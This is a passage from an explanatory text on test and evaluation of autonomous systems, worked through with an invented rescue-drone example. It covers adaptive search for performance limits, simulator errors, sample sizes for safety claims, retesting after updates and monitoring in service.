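The interval shrinks to 15 ÷ 2⁴, or 0.94 metres per second, and the limit of 10.1 lies inside it. At 20 runs per point, this takes 80 runs, a quarter of the grid's total.

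Testers see the results of 20 runs, however, and not the true success rate. Near the threshold, those results have a standard error of 0.102. Dividing it by the slope of the curve converts it into an error in wind speed:

- For Design A, 0.102 ÷ 0.183 gives 0.6 metres per second.
- For Design B, 0.102 ÷ 0.040 gives 2.6 metres per second.

A cliff is therefore much easier to locate than a gentle slope. If 14 successes in 20 count as a pass, a search for the drone's limit makes no mistakes in its first three steps about 92% of the time for Design A, but only about 34% of the time for Design B. The interval still shrinks to 0.94 metres per second for both drones, so the result for Design B looks far more precise than it is.

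Mistakes early in the search cause the largest errors. Design B has a true success rate of 0.81 at 7.5 metres per second, but a 7% chance of scoring fewer than 14 out of 20. The search would then permanently discard every wind speed above 7.5 metres per second, including the true limit of 12.5. A mistake at Design A's last step, where the result is close to a coin toss, would put the answer off by only 0.2 metres per second. Retesting the ends of the final interval would catch many of the serious errors.

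In a simulator, testers can get more precision by doing more runs. With 2,000 runs at each point, the error in Design B's limit falls to 0.26 metres per second. Four halvings then need 8,000 runs. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time would finish them in 40 hours, the time 80 half-hour searches take on a real hillside.

Halving is also reliable only if performance crosses the threshold just once. If the camera mount vibrated badly at 5 metres per second and nowhere else, the drone would pass at 7.5 and the search would not test any lower speeds. A few runs spread across the discarded ranges can reveal such failures.

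### Searching when several conditions vary

The limit can be plotted as a line when two conditions vary, such as wind and visibility, but with six it is a surface that nobody can draw. Testing six conditions at 16 levels each would mean nearly 17 million combinations, so testers fit a statistical model to the results of the runs they have done and use it to choose the next ones.

Testers often use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. For any untested combination of conditions, it predicts a success rate and gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from the conditions already tested. To locate the limit, testers divide the gap between the prediction and the threshold by the uncertainty, and run the combination with the smallest ratio. Here are four invented candidates for Design A.

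| Candidate (invented) | Predicted success rate | Uncertainty | Gap from 0.70 ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, visibility 10 km | 0.92 | 0.03 | 7.3 |
| 9 m/s, visibility 300 m | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 10 m/s, visibility 1 km | 0.66 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| 12 m/s, visibility 300 m | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

The second candidate comes next. The third has a prediction just as close to the threshold, but earlier runs have already shown that it fails. After each batch, testers refit the model and recalculate the table.

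The method works badly when its assumption does not hold. For example, if the drone's image recognition fails at scattered points inside the envelope, the model will smooth over those failures. Testers should therefore reserve some runs for points far from any earlier run, regardless of where the model predicts the limit.

### The search tool built at APL

Engineers at APL developed a search of this kind, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), for testing unmanned underwater vehicles. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) also grouped the results by type of outcome, so that a test engineer gets varied scenarios instead of many versions of one failure.

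Search-based testing looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in a scenario causes a large change in the result. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes the steps.

1. The engineer lists what can vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and how to score a run.
2. The tool runs a batch of simulations and fits a model to the scores.
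3. It picks new scenarios where the model predicts that results vary most and few earlier runs lie nearby.
4. After the last batch, it groups the results by outcome and returns pairs of neighbouring scenarios that ended differently.

In their example, a vehicle has to reach a waypoint and return before its fuel runs out. With an obstacle at 0.80 on the map's horizontal scale, the vehicle collides. With the obstacle at 0.79, it avoids the collision, calculates that it lacks the fuel for the detour, and goes home. The mission fails in both cases, so a measure based only on mission success would show no boundary between them. The engineers scored safety separately because the difference would matter a great deal to an owner. They advise keeping the number of scores small, because each extra one makes the search less focused.

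Developers need to know where the boundaries are to check a search method, so Mullins tested several methods on artificial functions with known boundaries. In one test, with eight inputs and four outputs, the method correctly identified which inputs affected which outputs. For the rescue service, that would mean learning that air pressure doesn't matter without having to remove it from the list by hand.

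The early version of the tool used a simulation in which the same scenario always ended the same way. For the 2019 article, the team added ocean currents and drift in the vehicle's navigation, then ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. The vehicle had to explore two survey areas and stay out of forbidden zones that its sonar couldn't detect. In three runs of one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in the first, missed part of the survey but stayed safe in another, and completed the survey but broke a safety rule in the other. The cause was the vehicle's error in estimating its own position. Its planning software didn't allow for that error, so even low levels caused failures.

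Randomness turns a sharp boundary into a zone of uncertainty. To find out how much randomness the adaptive search could tolerate, Mullins and colleagues used artificial functions to compare it with a Sobol design, which spreads runs evenly over the whole space. They counted how many runs fell close to the true boundary and measured how much of the boundary region the runs covered. The adaptive search did better while the zone was narrow, but its advantage faded as the zone widened. When the standard deviation of the zone reached 0.35 in the function's units, the whole space was uncertain, and the adaptive search spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol design.

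This agrees with the halving example. An error of 0.6 metres per second is 4% of the range from 0 to 15, while Design B's 2.6 is 17%. An adaptive search should save a great many runs on Design A and fewer on Design B.

A search for the most variable results can also concentrate runs in the wrong conditions. For an outcome that either succeeds or fails, the variance is P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 0.50, but the rescue service's threshold is 0.70. Design A's success rate passes through 0.50 at about 11.2 metres per second, only 1.1 above its limit, so the error is modest. Design B still succeeds 60% of the time at 15 metres per second, so the search would concentrate runs at the windiest end of the range and place few near the limit at 12.5. Testers can avoid this by averaging repeated runs and setting the search to target the threshold they care about.

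### Searching for the likeliest failure

A search program can control the gusts during a simulated flight and look for the most probable sequence that makes the drone fail. A designer can't work out that sequence from the drone's limit in steady wind alone.

If gusts are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of a sequence is proportional to e^(−½ × the sum of g²), where g is each gust's difference from the average wind in standard deviations. One gust of 4 standard deviations gives a sum of 16, while two consecutive gusts of 2 standard deviations give a sum of 8. The pair is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the single gust. If both sequences would push the drone into a tree, designers should deal with the pair first. The program keeps altering the gusts to find the sequence with the smallest sum among those that cause a failure.

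The result identifies the most likely failure but not the overall failure rate. A thousand rarer sequences might together cause more crashes than the most likely one. The ranking also depends on the gust model. On a real ridge, one strong gust often follows another, so treating gusts as independent would underestimate how often such pairs occur.

A search with no rule about likelihood tends to find absurd failures, since the easiest way to crash a simulated drone is to hit it with a 60-metre gust. Researchers on driverless cars had the same problem. According to *AdvSim* (2021), at least one earlier method of generating dangerous traffic produced movements that real vehicles couldn't make. *AdvSim* instead searches among physically feasible changes in how other road users behave.

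A scenario can be feasible and still be impossible for any design to survive. If a boulder falls on the landing site a tenth of a second before touchdown, every design fails, so the result doesn't help anyone choose between them. A simple check is to search, with full knowledge of what is coming, for a flight path that would have avoided the failure. If there isn't one, the scenario can't be used to judge the planner.

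### People playing the machine

None of these simulations includes the crew. The Defense Science Board suggested using "a surrogate machine system operated by a human" to involve operators before the machine works. Development testing and operational training could then begin well before the real system was available. Operators could work out how they would use it and say which decisions they wanted to delegate.

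People who believe they are working with a machine may give shorter instructions and make fewer allowances than they would for a colleague, which is a good reason to hide the human stand-in from the operators. The board didn't suggest this, but Grimm and colleagues had an experimenter pose as a software agent in their team experiments.

Before anyone writes the recognition software, the rescue service could have a hidden experimenter fly an ordinary remote-controlled drone as if it were Design B, and send the supervisor the requests for confirmation that the finished software would send. This would show how long real supervisors take to answer. If they take 3 minutes instead of 2, the simple queue model's limit for a 5-minute delay falls by more than half, from 0.30 requests a minute to 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13.

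A person standing in for a machine can give misleading results because people are too resourceful. An experimenter playing Design A would notice a gap between two strips and fly back to fill it, which Design A can't do. The drone would then seem to have no cliff. The experimenter therefore needs a script that limits what the "machine" can know, what it can do and how quickly it responds. One rule might be "turn to the next line after 90 seconds, wherever the aircraft is".

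Experimenters standing in for the software still have to use some judgement, even when they follow a script. Testers can measure how much by giving two experimenters the same recorded situations and counting how often they choose the same action. Once the real software exists, testers can run it on those situations too. In a hypothetical case where the software agrees with the experimenters on 170 of 200 decisions, the other 30 are cases where the rehearsals misrepresented its behaviour.

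One person can't convincingly play nine drones at once, so tests of a large fleet need recorded or computer-generated requests from most of the drones. Testers also have to script some of the faults they expect, including false alarms, because otherwise the crew will learn to trust a machine that never fails.

### How early numbers go wrong

The most serious error is to leave out a condition that matters. APL's first simulations of the underwater vehicle had no navigation drift, so they couldn't reveal that the planning software didn't account for it. A simulator of the hillside with perfectly steady wind would overstate Design A's limit. Extra runs would reduce the standard error, which measures only chance variation between runs, but they wouldn't correct the limit.

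The Defense Science Board saw the same danger in research on teams of robots. Simulation spares researchers the cost of capable vehicles and field trials, but the Board called reliance on it the primary barrier to relevant results. The same report also recommended more investment in modelling and simulation. The two positions are compatible if developers use simulation to prepare for field trials rather than replace them.

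One check is to add conditions back one at a time and see whether the limit changes. If turbulence lowers Design A's simulated limit from 13 to 10.5 metres per second (invented figures), the estimate is sensitive to the turbulence model, and a day of measuring real gusts would be more useful than another million runs. This check doesn't help with conditions nobody has thought of.

A less obvious problem is that tuning a design in the simulator can inflate its score. Suppose the makers of Design A try 50 settings of the planner in a wind of 12 metres per second, run 100 simulated searches for each, and keep the setting with the highest score. Even if every setting has a true success rate of 0.60, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the best of the 50 will score about 0.71 on average. The makers could then report that the drone passes the threshold of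 0.70 when no setting does.

Rerunning the chosen setting in new simulated winds would bring the score back to about 0.60, but it wouldn't expose a planner that had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as gusts that always come from the left. To catch that, testers need a second simulator, preferably built by other people from different data.

Early results also go out of date. In *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems*, Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021) argue that design-time checks are no longer sufficient for systems that adapt in use, because the checks rest on fixed assumptions about behaviour that changes. They add that physical parts wear out, and that AI software often takes little account of the health of its own sensors. For example, a camera with a scratched lens may miss walkers that the simulated camera detected easily. They propose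 continually updating the resilience model with data from the system in operation.

### What early results are good for

A simulator is usually sound for comparing two designs, because many of its errors affect both. If it overestimates both wind limits by 1.5 metres per second, Design B's limit is still 2.4 metres per second higher. Flying both designs through the same simulated gusts makes the comparison more precise. The truck researchers matched each attacked run with an undisturbed one for much the same reason. With 100 searches each in a 9-metre-per-second wind, the difference between 0.90 and 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.05 if the gusts are independent. If the drones fly through the same gusts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

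The comparison fails when an omission favours one side. A simulator with a perfect radio link makes Design B look better than it is but doesn't help Design A. Before relying on a ranking, engineers should check which design each listed omission helps.

Another sound use is choosing later tests, which was RAPT's main purpose. Field trials are expensive, so Mullins and colleagues see little point in running one whose outcome is already certain. Scenarios on either side of a simulated boundary are more informative, and Mullins reports that the tool supplied scenarios for trials with a real vehicle at the US Navy's Keyport range. If a trial shows that the simulated boundary is in the wrong place, it has still revealed an error in the simulator.

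Early results are a poor basis for certifying that a system is safe. Testers who see no failures in n independent runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so 30,000 clean runs would support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. A simulator can produce that many runs in a few days, but the claim applies only to the simulated hillside. Extending it to a real hillside requires evidence that the two are alike.

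Results from an adaptive search are even less suitable, because the search concentrates on conditions where failure is likely. Design A fails on only about 9% of the service's expected missions, but it could fail 400 of 1,000 runs in such a search. Search results can also understate the failure rate. Campean and colleagues point out that automatically generated test cases can't guarantee coverage of every scenario, so a search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

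The Defense Science Board asked for models whose predictions come with an estimate of their uncertainty. Its example was IBM's Watson, a computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave a confidence level with each answer. For Design A, a useful early record might read "wind limit 10.1 metres per second, give or take 0.6 from chance, simulated without turbulence, smoke or radio faults". The list of omissions is probably the most valuable part, because later testers can try those conditions first.

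## Checking the early measurements in later testing

A simulated limit is a prediction, so later tests should include the flights most likely to prove it wrong. For Design A, the invented search drone, the early record gives a wind limit of 10.1 metres per second and lists turbulence, smoke and radio faults as missing from the simulator. Live flights can check the limit, which measures robustness, and the slope beyond it, which measures brittleness. They can also show whether the omissions mattered.

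Suppose the simulator's success rates match those from the earlier trials over an open hill. The rescue service now plans 60 searches over a steep ridge with its own volunteers. All figures for this new trial are invented.

### Writing the prediction down first

The service has to keep the simulator's performance measure (walkers found within 30 minutes), its threshold of 0.70 and its mission conditions. Matching the conditions includes comparing wind speeds at the same height. On open, flat ground, a common rule of thumb is that wind speed rises with the one-seventh power of height. If the simulator uses the wind at the drone's height of 40 metres and the volunteers measure it on a 2-metre mast, their reading of 9 metres per second means about 9 × 20^(1/7), or 13.8, at the drone. Design A should find only about 17% of walkers in that wind, so a correct simulator would look badly wrong if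 the result were compared with its prediction for 9 metres per second.

Before the first flight, the service writes down the predicted curve and the results that would be consistent with it. Without that record, testers could easily decide after poor results that the prediction was never meant to cover ridges. If the prediction is right, each range in the table will include the result at least 95% of the time. The last column shows the actual results.

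| Wind (m/s) | Searches | Predicted success rate | Expected successes | Successes in the field (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 to 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.90 | 15 to 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.72 | 10 to 18 | 7 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.35 | 1 to 7 | 2 |

Two-thirds of the searches are close to the predicted limit. The searches at 3 metres per second check that the drone works in ordinary weather, and those at 12 metres per second measure how far performance falls.

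### Comparing the results and correcting the model

If the true success rate at 9 metres per second were 0.90, the chance of 11 or fewer successes in 20 would be

sum, for k from 0 to 11, of C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20 − k) = 0.00006

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k searches from 20. A result that poor would occur about 6 times in 100,000, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong for this ridge.

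The result is weaker evidence about where the limit is. A drone with a true success rate of 0.70 would still succeed in 11 or fewer of 20 flights about 11% of the time. A tester who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would now put the chance that the true rate is below 0.70 at about 93%. The limit is therefore probably below 9 metres per second, but the service can't be sure from these 20 flights alone.

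The results at 3 and 12 metres per second fall within their expected ranges, so if the service had flown only at those speeds, it would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. The light-wind flights still help to find the cause. If the drone had found only five of ten walkers in a light wind, the service would have looked for a fault that occurs in any weather, such as a badly focused camera.

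The new limit depends on how testers correct the curve. A straight line between the field results at 3 and 9 metres per second crosses the threshold at 6.4. Shifting the simulated curve 1.9 metres per second towards lower speeds, so that it passes through the field result at 9, gives a limit of 8.2. The second correction seems better because it also comes close to the field results at 10 and 12 metres per second, predicting success rates of 0.37 and 0.16. A sensible next step is to fly 20 searches at 7.5 metres per second, where the straight line predicts about 13 successes and the shifted curve about 17.

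Neither correction explains the error. Turbulence is an obvious possible cause, so the makers could measure the gusts on the ridge and add them to the simulator. If the simulated success rate at 9 metres per second then fell to about 0.55, turbulence would be a likely cause. The service should check the revised simulator against new flights, since the makers adjusted it to fit the first 60.

A simulator can match the average result in the field and still give the wrong failure rate. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of results as well as their mean. In an invented example, searches average 22 minutes in both the simulator and the field, but the standard deviation is 3 minutes in the simulator and 6 in the field. If the times are normally distributed, 0.4% of simulated searches run past 30 minutes, compared with 9% of real ones.

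Testers also can't set the wind to exactly 9 metres per second, so a fairer comparison uses the wind recorded on each flight. They run those conditions through the simulator many times to get a probability of success for each flight, then add up the probabilities. If the total for the 20 flights is 17.2, they should compare the 11 successes with 17.2, not with the 18 predicted for the planned conditions. Using probabilities also allows for behaviour that varies between identical runs, because one failed flight doesn't contradict a prediction of 0.90.

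The volunteers also complicate the comparison. Suppose that in three of the 11 successful searches, a volunteer noticed a gap between strips and took over the controls. The drone then succeeded alone at most eight times. The makers should compare that figure with their simulator's results, because the simulator doesn't include volunteers, while the rescue service cares more about the 11. Recording every takeover provides both numbers from the same flights.

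### How many runs a claim needs

Safety claims usually concern rare failures, which take many more flights to rule out. The 3 ÷ n rule used for simulator runs approximates an exact calculation. If a system fails at a rate r, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − r)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, testers need enough failure-free runs to bring this probability down to 0.05 or less. For a rate of 5%, they need 59 runs, since 0.95^59 is 0.048. For a rate of 1%, they need 299.

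A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of runs required.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 30% | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The top row corresponds to the rescue service's threshold of 0.70. Such a test is difficult to pass, even for a drone that meets the threshold. Design B finds 83% of walkers in a 6-metre wind, yet it would complete 19 searches with two or fewer failures only about 35% of the time. To give a good drone a reasonable chance of passing, the service would have to plan a longer trial that allows more failures.

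Testers have to set the number of runs before they start. A drone that fails on 5% of its flights has less than a 5% chance of completing its first 59 without a failure. But if its makers keep flying until they get 59 clean flights in a row, they will eventually succeed, after about 390 flights on average.

The claim also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the service chose the winds for 59 flights in proportion to its expected missions, about three would be in winds of 12 metres per second or more. Even if those three flights had no failures, the failure rate in those winds could still be as high as 63%, at the same level of confidence.

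Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) raise a stronger objection in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that statistical sampling can't cover everything an advanced autonomous system may meet, because nobody knows how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur. Simple automation such as anti-lock brakes doesn't have this problem because it responds to few inputs. The objection applies to claims about all future use, but a sample can still show that a drone often fails on a particular ridge, as in the invented trial.

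Extra aircraft don't necessarily add variety to the sample. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes and may fail at the same time. Flying five copies of Design A for 12 searches each tests one planner 60 times, and doesn't show that the other four drones would keep working when one fails.

Some claims cannot practically be tested. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the US military accepts systems containing explosives and similar materials after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, or even one in 10 million. Supporting the first figure by testing alone would take about 3 million runs without a catastrophe, or about 170 years of continuous flying at half an hour per run.

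Engineers in this position build an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a particular use. Tate (2019) warns in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". For Design A, the claim might be that crews can rely on it in winds of up to 6 metres per second on this ridge. The service would have to explain how the simulated curve, the 60 flights and the gust measurements support that limit. It would also have to answer objections, for example that all the flights were in summer.

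### What to repeat after an update

Strictly, 59 flights without a failure support a claim only about the software version used on those flights. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that rapid configuration changes make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests. But repeating every test after every update would take too long.

One remedy is code isolation, in which developers separate safety-critical software, such as flight control, from the rest so that a fault in one part can't spread to another. The Department of Defense recommends thorough testing for changes to critical modules and limited testing for changes to other modules. The method costs more at the start and depends on a modular design.

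For the search drone, the service might use a list like this one.

| Change (hypothetical) | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New colours on the supervisor's map | A few ordinary searches, timing the supervisor's answers |
| New route planner | Searches near the wind limit, with and without GPS |
| Retrained image recognition | Stored photographs covering every level of light, ground cover and walker position, then live searches |
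| New camera, same software | The same photographic conditions, with new pictures |
| No change for a year | A small set of searches near the limit, to check for wear |

The list includes the map colours because a change to isolated code can still affect the people who use it. If requests for confirmation become harder to see, supervisors will take longer to answer, even though the update didn't change the flight software. The list also includes the new camera because a change of sensor can alter the data the software receives.

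A few live flights won't reveal a modest decline. If the old version found 18 walkers in 20 searches and the new one finds 15, the difference in success rate is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.12, so chance could easily explain it. Most of the testing for such declines has to use simulations and stored data, with live flights to confirm that the simulator still matches the aircraft. Testers should add every past failure to the stored tests and keep some cases hidden from the developers.

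The time between updates limits how much checking people can do. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes three cases. Software that recognises major combat equipment changes rarely, so people can check each version. Systems for suppressing improvised bombs may need new versions within days or hours, so they need automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results. An electronic warfare system may have to adapt in real time, faster than anyone can react. Here the board wants limits on the system's inputs and outputs, and wants those limits tested before deployment. Where possible, it also wants an alert when the system receives data unlike its training data.

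A system that learns in service changes without an update, so test results describe it only as it was when tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could then affect how it handles other brown terrain. The rescue service would need to repeat a fixed set of tests at intervals, or save a copy of the learned software each month and treat it as a new version.

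### Spreading the tests over a system's life

The US military has traditionally tested systems in separate phases, with developmental testing first and operational testing later. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense instead advocates continuous testing, in which a single team starts early, uses each result to plan the next test, and continues after the system enters service. The department treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too heavily.

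Testers can also combine real equipment, simulators that people often operate, and computer-generated forces or surroundings, which is called live, virtual and constructive testing. The Department of Defense suggests starting mostly with computer models and adding people and real equipment as the system matures. The rescue service could fly the real Design A high above an empty field while its software receives images of a simulated ridge, so a wrong turn would only hit a simulated cliff. The wind would be real, but the gusts would be those of the field, so this test couldn't replace the flights over the ridge.

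The Defense Science Board criticises the current practice of tying tests to programme milestones, with operational testing linked to initial production. It expects this rigid approach to fail for AI systems that have to change quickly. The board notes that people learn a lot about a system's performance after formal testing ends, and it recommends collecting data and users' comments from training and operations to guide improvements.

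Continuous testing may weaken the testers' independence. A team that works beside the developers for years learns of faults early but may also come to share the developers' assumptions. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulations to keep evaluations separate from the developers' goals. As a similar precaution for the drone, its makers could improve the simulator while someone else chooses the test flights used to check it.

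Programmes also have to recognise that they need special tests. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. Porter and colleagues, who also work at IDA, attribute this partly to disagreement over definitions and say that budgets or politics may have played a part.

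The Department of Defense also says that current policy doesn't always support continuous testing, and that it may be optimistic to assume that contractors' tests, developmental tests, operational tests and operator training can be combined efficiently. Its guidebook entries on continuous testing, code isolation and testing after acceptance list benefits and drawbacks but no results from programmes that have tried these methods. The case for them therefore rests mainly on reasoning and professional judgement. It is a good case, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how many failures the methods would prevent.

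### Obstacles to testing near the limit

Safety rules at a test range tend to restrict the flights that reveal the most about a system's limits, because those flights are also among the most likely to end in a crash. The Department of Defense reports that participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems rated safety the most critical challenge. Tests may have to begin before anyone fully understands the hazards.

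One remedy is runtime assurance, in which a simpler and more predictable monitor watches the autonomous software and intervenes when the system approaches danger. The monitor makes riskier flights possible, but testers can't see how the flights it stops would have ended. Suppose it stops six of 20 searches in a strong wind, and the drone finds the walker in five of the other 14 (invented figures). Leaving out the stopped flights gives a success rate of 36%. Without the monitor, the rate could have been anywhere from 25%, if all six had failed, to 55%, if all six had succeeded. Testers should report that range. Tate adds that more testing is needed because the monitor and the main software interact.

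Live tests may have to wait for the right conditions. If a wind of 12 metres per second blows on one day in 25 and the team can fly eight searches on such a day, 20 searches will take three windy days, or about 75 days of waiting. Substitute aircraft reduce the cost of a crash. The Department of Defense describes testing software on foam hobby aircraft, then small drones, then a specially equipped fighter, before it flies on its intended aircraft. Using substitutes doesn't shorten the wait for wind, so the service should have its equipment and volunteers ready before windy weather is forecast.

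Black-box software is a harder problem, because testers who can't see how a system reaches its decisions can't safely infer what it will do in a situation they haven't tested. Sparrow and colleagues want instruments that show whether a bad decision began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. For the nine failed searches at 9 metres per second, testers might find from the drone's logs that it never photographed the walker in seven cases and failed to recognise the walker in two. The makers would then know to work on the route planner first.

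Such instruments can also show when a system succeeds for the wrong reason. Tate describes an analysis of PilotNet, NVIDIA's self-steering system, that identified which parts of the camera image most influenced the steering. The road surface had almost no influence, and the system relied on features that indicate where the road isn't. Steering tests on roads with clear edges would probably not reveal this, but the finding suggests that a track without clear edges would be a good next test. The example shows that testers can get useful evidence from a real neural network, but not that they can use this evidence to predict the system's failures.

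Companies sometimes refuse to give testers access. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary concerns have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes. They recommend that the government obtain rights to the decision software and the data it generates, which is easiest before it signs the contract. Even when testers have access, recording equipment takes up space, adds weight and uses power, and the volume of data can overwhelm analysts.

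For systems too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate convincingly, Porter and colleagues suggest treating them like medical residents. The system starts by using its least risky ability under supervision, and records what it would have done with riskier ones. It gains more freedom as those decisions prove sound. The rescue service could let Design B search alone but require a volunteer to approve each descent towards a possible walker. After 500 requests, the service could compare the drone's choices with the volunteers' and examine every disagreement. This method also has a limit, because the drone never carries out the descents that volunteers refuse, so nobody learns whether it would have cleared the trees.

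### Monitoring after fielding

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring through data logs and users' reports, regular tests in realistic scenarios, and teams that try to make the fielded system fail. These activities cost money, may interrupt normal work, and raise questions about data security and privacy.

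Porter and colleagues propose building in equipment and data links from the start to record a system's behaviour and deliver the data to those who need it, so that testers could learn from exercises and missions they couldn't attend. For the drone, the record should include the wind, light and visibility of every search, the software version, and each occasion when a person took over. Without a record of the conditions, the service couldn't compare field results with the predicted curve.

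Suppose the service buys Design B and flies 40 searches in its first winter, 20 in winds of 3 metres per second and 20 in winds of 9. The predicted success rates are 0.85 and 0.79, so it should expect about seven failures (20 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.21). It records 14 (another invented figure). If the predictions were right, 14 or more failures would occur less than once in 100 such winters. The service should investigate, starting with whatever has changed since the trials, such as the software, the crews or the type of terrain.

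Comparing the winter's success rate of 65% with the yearly average of 83% would have been misleading, because some of the difference comes from the weather. A calm season can hide a decline, because the average can stay high while the drone's limit falls. Flight logs leave out the weather that crews avoid, so the service should also record searches for which the crew chose not to launch, and repeat a few supervised flights near the limit each year.
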